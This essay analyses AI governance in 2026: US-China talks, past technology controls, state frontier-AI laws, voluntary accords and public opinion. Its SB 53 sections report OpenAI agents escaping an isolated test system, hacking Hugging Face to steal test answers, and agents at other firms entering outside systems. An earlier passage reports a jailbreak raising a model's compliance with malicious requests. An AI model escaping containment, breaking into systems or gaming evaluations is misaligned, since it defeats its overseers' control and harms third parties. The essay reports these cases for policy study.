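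Detection may improve. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires licences for exports of AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and stops Chinese firms from renting large numbers of chips they aren't allowed to buy. FAI's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* describes the Chip Security Act, which would require technology that verifies where advanced chips are. A House committee passed the bill 42 to 0 in March. The same technology could one day help inspectors enforce a treaty, though it wouldn't cover chips China makes for itself.

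Inspectors don't have to catch every violation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, restraint can be the better choice once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than 1. If inspectors caught one cheat in four, the penalty would have to be more than 4. But it is hard to find a penalty that large which one nuclear power could safely impose on another.

### What states agreed in 2026

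Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed guardrails for AI earlier in the year but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same terms from the Chinese side. Neither country has promised to limit anything it builds. The White House didn't define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Stan also quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who said such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

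The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). At the same talks he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

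Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but his call does not bind any country.

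None of these agreements includes inspections or penalties, so none could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the rivals are already in an assurance game, regular talks could still help by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. Both governments could also learn from the incident channel how often AI goes wrong, and so how little they might gain by developing more advanced AI first.

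Each side still has reasons for doubt. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for US models. Chinese officials have heard Kratsios reject global governance and seen Washington tighten its chip rules days before the Shenzhen summit.

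### Whether domestic rules weaken a country

Opponents of regulation say that rules take time and money from the companies that keep a country ahead. Anthropic says that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models before testing them properly, and might make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours preparing to slow AI down, but doubts that the benefits of doing so clearly outweigh the harm, since governments may regulate badly. It would limit any slowdown to work that could cause serious and irreversible damage.

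Mowshowitz, however, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Some rules may even strengthen a country's position. If Chinese companies gain much from stolen algorithms, a law requiring American companies to guard their algorithms better would lengthen the American lead. Incident reports take some staff time, but that is trivial compared with a lead of several months.

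How much a rule hurts national competitiveness depends mostly on how much it slows research and how much rivals slow down too. A country that is ahead can give up some of its lead for safety without losing all of it. American companies have been ahead throughout, and Congress has not yet required them to give up any of their lead.

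## What past technologies and existing AI rules show

Optimists about AI governance cite the repair of the ozone layer and the near-absence of human cloning, while pessimists cite the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons and the failure of American controls on encryption. AI regulation also has a short record of its own, including California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

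### Six attempts to control a technology

| Technology and rule | Speed of the technology | Actors | Means of checking | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: moratorium (1974), Asilomar (1975) | Fast | Dozens of laboratories at first | Grant conditions, local safety committees | Weakened bacteria, sealed laboratories | The pause held, and the rules later loosened |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals: Montreal Protocol (1987) | Slow | A few big producers, many users | Trade data, air samples | Available within a few years | Almost complete phase-out |
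| Nuclear weapons: test bans (from 1963), Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Fast at first, then slower | Few states able to build them | Seismometers, satellites, inspectors | Underground tests, protection by allies | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons: Convention (1972) | Slow, then faster with genetic engineering | Few state programmes | None | Nuclear weapons | Massive Soviet cheating |
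| Human cloning and heritable gene editing: national bans (from the 1990s) | Fast | Many clinics and laboratories | Licences, journals, colleagues | IVF with embryo screening | No confirmed clone, three known edited children |
| Encryption: US export controls (relaxed in 2000) | Fast | Thousands of programmers | Export licences | Foreign software | Strong encryption spread anyway |

The regulation of recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, is the best example of rules keeping up with a fast science. In July 1974, two years after the first such work, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. By June 1976 the US National Institutes of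 Health had made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them within a few years, once the dangers looked smaller than many had feared. But scientists gave up little by waiting, because the pause lasted about seven months and nobody yet had a product to sell. The grant conditions also didn't bind private companies, though most followed them voluntarily.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a common ingredient of spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, and at first it only required them to halve their use of CFCs. Members then tightened it repeatedly. They can vote for stricter limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals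 with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive.

Compliance with the CFC ban is unusually easy to check because the gases spread around the world, so scientists can detect a secret factory from another continent. In 2018 they noticed that one banned CFC was disappearing from the air too slowly, and they later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. Emissions fell again within about two years. Regulators can't check AI rules this way, because a secret training run releases no such gas.

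The nuclear and biological treaties involved the same rival superpowers, but only the nuclear ones included ways to detect violations. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from far away. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the air until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed weapons development, so whether it worked depends on which outcome people wanted.

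The Non-Proliferation Treaty did more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but nine have them today. Inspections helped, though Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and South Korea also gave those countries less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

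The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Most other members seem to have complied, perhaps partly because germ weapons are unreliable on a battlefield.

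Human cloning shows that restraint doesn't always need a strong treaty. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997 and had cloned monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Many countries ban human cloning, the public finds it repellent, and most people who want a child have better options. The norm against editing embryos is weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Few researchers followed him, so the norm survived. But one violation could do far more harm with AI, because people can copy a dangerous model.

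Encryption is the closest of the six to AI, since it is also software with many uses. Until the late 1990s the US government generally let companies export only weak versions. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. The controls did have an effect, but it was mostly harmful. Many foreign users of American browsers had weak protection throughout the 1990s, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could exploit leftover "export-grade" encryption on many websites. In Hirschman's terms, this supports the perversity objection better than the futility one. Controls on AI models that anyone can download may fail in the same way, but training a frontier model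 requires scarce hardware, which PGP did not.

### How often restraint works

Six famous cases can't show how common restraint is. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a longer list of valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Small obstacles can also delay something very valuable. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

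Grace guesses from this that economic forces are weaker than most people think. She also suspects that people who worry about AI have a bad habit of treating any pressure as if it were infinitely strong. This habit would lead them to dismiss a rule because it won't stop every dangerous project, or a delay because it can't last forever.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often states show restraint with technology. His examples include weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. The reasons for restraint ranged from fear of the risks to feuds between officials. People remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they decided against, and when a state drops a project, later observers may assume that it would never have worked. Maas lists about 160 candidate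 cases, many of which need much more research.

A list of successes can't give a success rate without a matching list of failures, which nobody has made. 160 successes would be a rate of 80% if people had tried to restrain 200 technologies, but about 3% if they had tried to restrain 5,000. Maas's argument about forgotten cases suggests that the 160 are an undercount, but failed attempts are easy to forget too.

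Some of these cases may not be examples of restraint. Electric cars were as popular as petrol ones in the United States around 1900, and Maas attributes their decline to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine. Poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Grace herself wonders whether nuclear and biological weapons "just aren't useful". But she argues that an AI system that would probably destroy its builders is useless to them too, and that they need only understand this to decide not to build it.

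Maas concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Many abandoned projects were far from completion, had uncertain rewards and produced nothing to sell in the meantime, and often a single institution controlled them. AI companies earn money from every generation of models. AI also has far more uses than a CFC or a bomb, so a broad limit on it would sacrifice more benefits. None of the six technologies in the table could do the research needed to improve itself. Governments agreed on a treaty 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, and AI could change beyond recognition in that time.

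Nuclear weapons come closest to providing a base rate, because historians have tried to count the attempts. Maas cites between 31 and 38 weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten states built a bomb, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own, so about seven in ten stopped short. But some stopped under duress, and nearly all were followers, while the states at the frontier, the United States and the Soviet Union, went ahead. A similar pattern in AI would leave a few countries with very powerful systems and keep most others from building them.

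The record shows that people can sometimes hold back a technology that promises wealth or military power, but we can't use it to reliably estimate the chance of doing so with AI. In these six cases, control worked best when there were few producers, violations were easy to see and acceptable substitutes existed. Frontier AI has few producers, but violations are hard to see from outside. Weaker models may be an acceptable substitute for a company that wants help with its accounts, but not for a government that wants a military advantage.

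### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 lets each large frontier developer write its own safety framework and choose its methods, but the company must follow whatever it publishes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework must also cover models that only the company's employees use.

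California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send it regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, and the state attorney general enforces the law. The law also protects whistleblowers.

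New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits do not start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

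California has no such audits. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

Several leading companies had frameworks before any state required them, so a published framework is weak evidence that the law has changed anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored what the industry already did, became law. SB 53 adds a penalty for breaking a framework or misleading people about it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that this is the right place to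 start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence about AI's risks that lawmakers can use in later laws. By that standard, the law could be useful even if it changes no company's decisions in its first year, as long as the evidence reaches the state.

### The first tests of SB 53

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes an early accusation under the law. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it a "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model, in case it deceived people or sabotaged safety research, but OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

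OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no fine under SB 53 has become public since.

The dispute shows how much freedom a company keeps when it writes its own rules, since it can write them vaguely and then choose the reading that suits it. But because of the law, a broken safety promise that would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI in 2025 could have cost the company millions of dollars in 2026, though it still put the model on sale.

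In a much more serious incident in July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, on a computer system it thought was isolated. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the attack.

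*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the AI incident laws in California, New York and Illinois arguably didn't cover this attack. The laws list the same four categories of reportable incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the developer wasn't testing for that behaviour and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It wasn't clear that the attack met all of these conditions.

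A California official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law also didn't cover later disclosures of AI agents at Anthropic and Meta getting into other organisations' systems.

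Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition has a basic flaw, because officials often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or how much an incident raises the risk, until they have the information a report would give them. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even when nobody gets hurt, and would let an agency update the list of reportable events. The drafters could have written both rules in 2025, so the gap came from a choice about scope and had little to do with AI's speed.

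SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the attack. Nobody can know whether the bill would have prevented the attack, since auditors might have missed the flaw in the test system. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants a stronger version of SB 53.

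### Enforcement through older law

Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up an AI accountability programme. After the attack, he subpoenaed OpenAI, as Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports, and a coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company.

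On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, claiming that its way of developing AI is a public nuisance and that its promises about safety are deceptive (Associated Press, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has.

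These broad legal claims long predate frontier AI. If Bonta wins, the case will support the argument that general law can deal with new technology without a new statute. If he loses, that may mean SB 53 was too narrow and the older law too vague. The lawsuit came four months after the attack, which is fast for a court case but slow compared with the pace of AI research.

### Promises to the White House

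The federal government has preferred agreements to rules. On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

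The Accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | To set up a team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of 2026 | To engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | To publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
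| End of January 2027 | To adopt basic internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | To try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

None of these deadlines had passed by early December, so there was no record of compliance to judge. The companies should have auditors under the Accord at least a year before Illinois requires audits, which supports the view that soft law is quicker. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and keep training models as before.

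The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the deal has a giant loophole and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited audits, so it would benefit from stricter requirements. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. Missing a deadline, which now leads only to bad publicity, could then lead to a penalty.

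### What changed companies' decisions

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains frontier models with no live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

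Legal pressure may have contributed to the pause, but the pause doesn't show that law works. Bonta had announced his investigation and other states were asking questions, and a company that expects a lawsuit may become more careful before any judge rules. OpenAI also had reasons of its own to stop, because its models had already broken into another firm's servers and it had a lot to lose if that happened again. The White House Accord can't have caused the pause, because the companies signed it nine days after the pause began.

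It is even harder to tell whether SB 53 caused an earlier pause. In August OpenAI said a coming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reports that it paused some internal work on the model until its security improved. If OpenAI's framework required the pause, so did SB 53, because the law makes companies follow their frameworks. OpenAI might well have paused without the law, but with it, a manager who wanted to ignore the threshold would have risked a fine as well as objections from colleagues.

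OpenAI's disclosure had similarly mixed causes. The company had no clear legal duty to reveal its part in the July attack, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier. OpenAI then let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate voluntarily, but it set the limits of the inquiry. They could study only 18 days of activity, although the company had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A law could have given investigators access to the whole period.

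Voluntary restraint may also be easy to withdraw. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, warns that many of them are quietly walking back their commitments, KQED reports. SB 53 makes this harder to do quietly because a company has to publish and explain changes to its framework, but the company can still weaken it.

Amodei defends these disclosure laws as the best option while the risks were still unclear, but thinks they are no longer enough. He proposes letting the government test AI models and block their release, based on the rules for aircraft. Anthropic would have to pass the same tests, though it might gain if its rivals found them harder to pass. Such a rule would be much easier to evaluate than SB 53, because if an agency blocked a company from releasing a finished model, it would be clear that the law had changed the outcome.

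## How fast progress changes what people believe about governance

The futility argument can discourage regulation even if it is wrong, because voters and officials who think no rule can work have little reason to demand or write one. To find out whether rapid AI progress makes people think this way, researchers have to separate three beliefs: that AI is moving too fast, that governments should regulate it, and that regulation can work. Most surveys measure the first or the second, but only the third contradicts the futility argument.

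### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also said AI was advancing too quickly.

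Most Americans also want more regulation. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more and 12% wanted less. Support had risen six points since December 2025, and even among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support was even higher, at 86%, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

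Fewer pollsters ask whether regulation can work. The nearest question is about confidence in the government, and 67% of Pew's respondents had little or none that it would regulate AI effectively. Many Americans with such doubts still seem to want more regulation. If 66% want more and 67% doubt that the government will do it well, at least 33% hold both views. This minimum is rough because the two figures come from different polls eight months apart.

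People can also expect companies to build advanced AI and still want strict rules for it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. In it, 75% expected companies to build AI that performs as well as skilled human experts, and half expected them to do so with minimal safeguards. Yet nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Among people who knew most about what AI could already do, 86% expected expert-level AI, compared with 59% of those who knew least, and the better-informed group also called more strongly for regulation.

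### Doubts that speed doesn't explain

People may doubt the government for reasons unrelated to the speed of AI. Pew surveys found that between 2024 and 2026, confidence in the government rose among supporters of one party and fell among supporters of the other.

| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 67% | +5 points |
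| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 70% | 61% | −9 points |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 54% | 74% | +20 points |

AI moved equally fast for everybody, but a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Suppose this change pushed the two groups by equal amounts in opposite directions, while everything else pushed them together. Then the change of president accounts for

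(20 + 9) / 2 = 14.5 points

and everything else for

(20 − 9) / 2 = 5.5 points.

Faster AI may have caused some of those 5.5 points, but so may anything else that made both groups more doubtful.

Answers to a similar question in Fox News polls changed even less. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters in January 2026 lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that 36% were confident, down from 39% in 2023. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks AI could complete grew at least fiftyfold between the two polls. Perhaps voters didn't connect AI's progress with the government's ability to regulate it, or perhaps they had already decided in 2023 that the government couldn't keep up.

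RealClearPolling also says voters think AI is moving "too fast for the government to properly regulate it", but that claim combines the answers to two separate questions. A voter could think AI is moving too fast because it threatens jobs, and distrust the government because of its record on other issues.

Some people doubt that politicians want to regulate AI. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Utah schoolteacher Stephanie Stewart complains that President Trump is letting AI companies do whatever they want. According to the article, Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China will gain an advantage. Stewart objects to his decision, so slower AI progress wouldn't resolve her complaint. In the poll the article reports, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

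Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Of those asked, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% AI companies. Only 17% trusted nobody on the list, far fewer than the 67% who doubt the government, so many doubters apparently think somebody else could regulate it.

### An experiment with three timelines

Polls can't show that the speed of AI progress changes people's opinions, because people who already dislike AI may more readily say it is moving too fast. Researchers can test for an effect by randomly choosing who is told that AI is coming soon. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University did this with 2,440 US adults in March 2024. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises their study.

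UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which three groups read forecasts that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no timeline. Each text said experts believed that machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of worker, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's. They also reported how sure they were, how much they worried about losing work, and whether they supported various government policies.

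Menon and Zhang found that shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about losing their jobs. Shorter timelines also didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. They suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

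This result is evidence against the idea that people demand more from government once they hear how soon AI will arrive. Menon and Zhang compare it with earlier research in which making a risk feel closer didn't necessarily increase support for policies against it. But the forecasts also barely affected when participants expected job losses. Someone who doesn't believe a forecast has no reason to change their mind about policy, so the result is weak evidence about people who do believe that AI is moving very fast.

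The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. For a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points. The six-point rise in support for regulation that Navigator measured would barely exceed that margin.

The policies were also mostly about employment. Someone whose view on basic income didn't change might still want the government to test frontier models. Menon and Zhang didn't ask whether any of the policies would work, so their results can't show whether short timelines make people think governance is futile.

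### Wanting a rule and acting for it

Believing that governing AI is futile might affect what people do more than what they say they want. Someone can favour a law but not campaign for it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) measured both among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024.

Some participants read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician, while others read nothing. In an optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In a pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and in a balanced one, called the future uncertain and mentioned both possibilities. The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and offered them a choice of three petitions on Change.org.

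| Statement | Change in demand for intervention | Change in willingness to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

Among participants given no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they were willing to sign a petition. The balanced statement made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to say they would sign a petition. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed one on the website.

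None of the statements was about how fast AI was moving or whether laws could control it, so the drop may have had nothing to do with a sense of futility. The drop came mainly from people without clear views about AI and jobs, who may have become less sure which petition to support. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups.

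### Experts and local officials

The European panel in *Governing rapid technological change* came closer to addressing futility. The study used a Policy Delphi, which collects experts' arguments and disagreements over several rounds. It involved 29 experts in 2024, mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks and campaign groups. In the first round, 18 of the 22 respondents (81%) expected AI to outpace governments over the next ten years. They were rating a statement that this would result in "regulatory gaps", which is a much weaker claim than that regulation can't affect the outcome.

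The experts doubted that the policies they wanted would be adopted. Although 86% of them thought strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, only 28% thought it was likely. The researchers call this a "desirability-probability gap" and link it partly to the speed of AI progress, but they also mention rivalry between the great powers and the weakness of the United Nations. The survey can't show how much each of these contributed.

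Eighty percent of the experts disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation, and 84% thought it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce the AI Act. About a third expected the Act's approach to remain suitable as AI improved, and about a quarter expected it not to. One panellist rejected the idea that law lags technology, arguing that regulation sets out values that new technologies have to meet. Only one person from industry took part in the round that asked about self-regulation, and a panel with more industry members might have trusted self-regulation more.

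Local officials in the United States became much more supportive of regulating AI after a visible jump in its capabilities. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 a year later, after its release. Support for regulation rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

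Hatz and colleagues think further advances could produce similar jumps in support. They can't rule out other causes, such as the press coverage that followed ChatGPT. But their result suggests why Menon and Zhang found so little effect. People may react more to an advance they can see than to a predicted date. The officials had lived through a year in which anyone could try the new technology, whereas Menon and Zhang's participants had read a short text about experts' predictions.

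The officials were less confident about their own part, with 52% saying they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI and only 30% saying they felt adequately informed. Feeling uninformed is different from believing that regulation can't work, but it may lead officials to that belief, or lead them to leave the decisions to companies that seem to know more. Training could help, however fast AI advances.

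### How Amodei changed his mind

Dario Amodei's essays show how accelerating progress can change someone's view of governance. He thought the 2023 proposals to pause AI "made little sense" because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

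Amodei supported light regulation, and in 2025 Anthropic backed disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. Amodei thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but he didn't know what form such risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law written too early could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He also says it was hard to persuade policymakers to do more while AI looked like an ordinary consumer product.

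By June 2026, Amodei wanted binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability he considered a risk to banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might follow soon. He worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, but he concluded that governments should now be able to block dangerous models.

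In September he went further and called for slower progress. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In November he proposed specific measures to slow progress, including the 60- to 90-day waiting period.

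Speed was therefore only one of his reasons, and the essays don't show whether acceleration alone would have been enough. He was also waiting for evidence, much as scholars who see value in delay recommend, and he got it. His view of a slowdown changed because researchers can now learn a lot from today's more advanced models about how AI goes wrong, so he thinks an extra year is worth much more now than it was in 2023. The futility argument leaves out this reason. If he is right, progress in AI has made at least one kind of rule more useful.

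### The employees who signed, and those who gave up

Two months before Amodei called for slower progress, he and other employees of frontier companies signed the statement in *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for tools to slow AI down. The signatories include people who are helping to speed up AI development, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

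Several people who signed a request for government action say the pace of AI progress has surprised them. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, writes that the recent pace has been "a shock" even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities, and concludes that the world needs much better coordination. Stephanie Chan, a scientist at Google, says AI keeps advancing faster than she predicts, even though she keeps updating her predictions. She thinks it may outpace the ability of societies and states to adapt. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worries that safety efforts won't keep up with new models that arrive every couple of weeks. All three signed the request even though they accept something close to the futility argument's first premise.

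John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly for a different reason, which was to create "common knowledge" that AI companies may need ways to coordinate. In the assurance game, each side holds back only if it expects the other to, so a public list of names could make restraint more likely even before any law exists. Schulman would also like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved.

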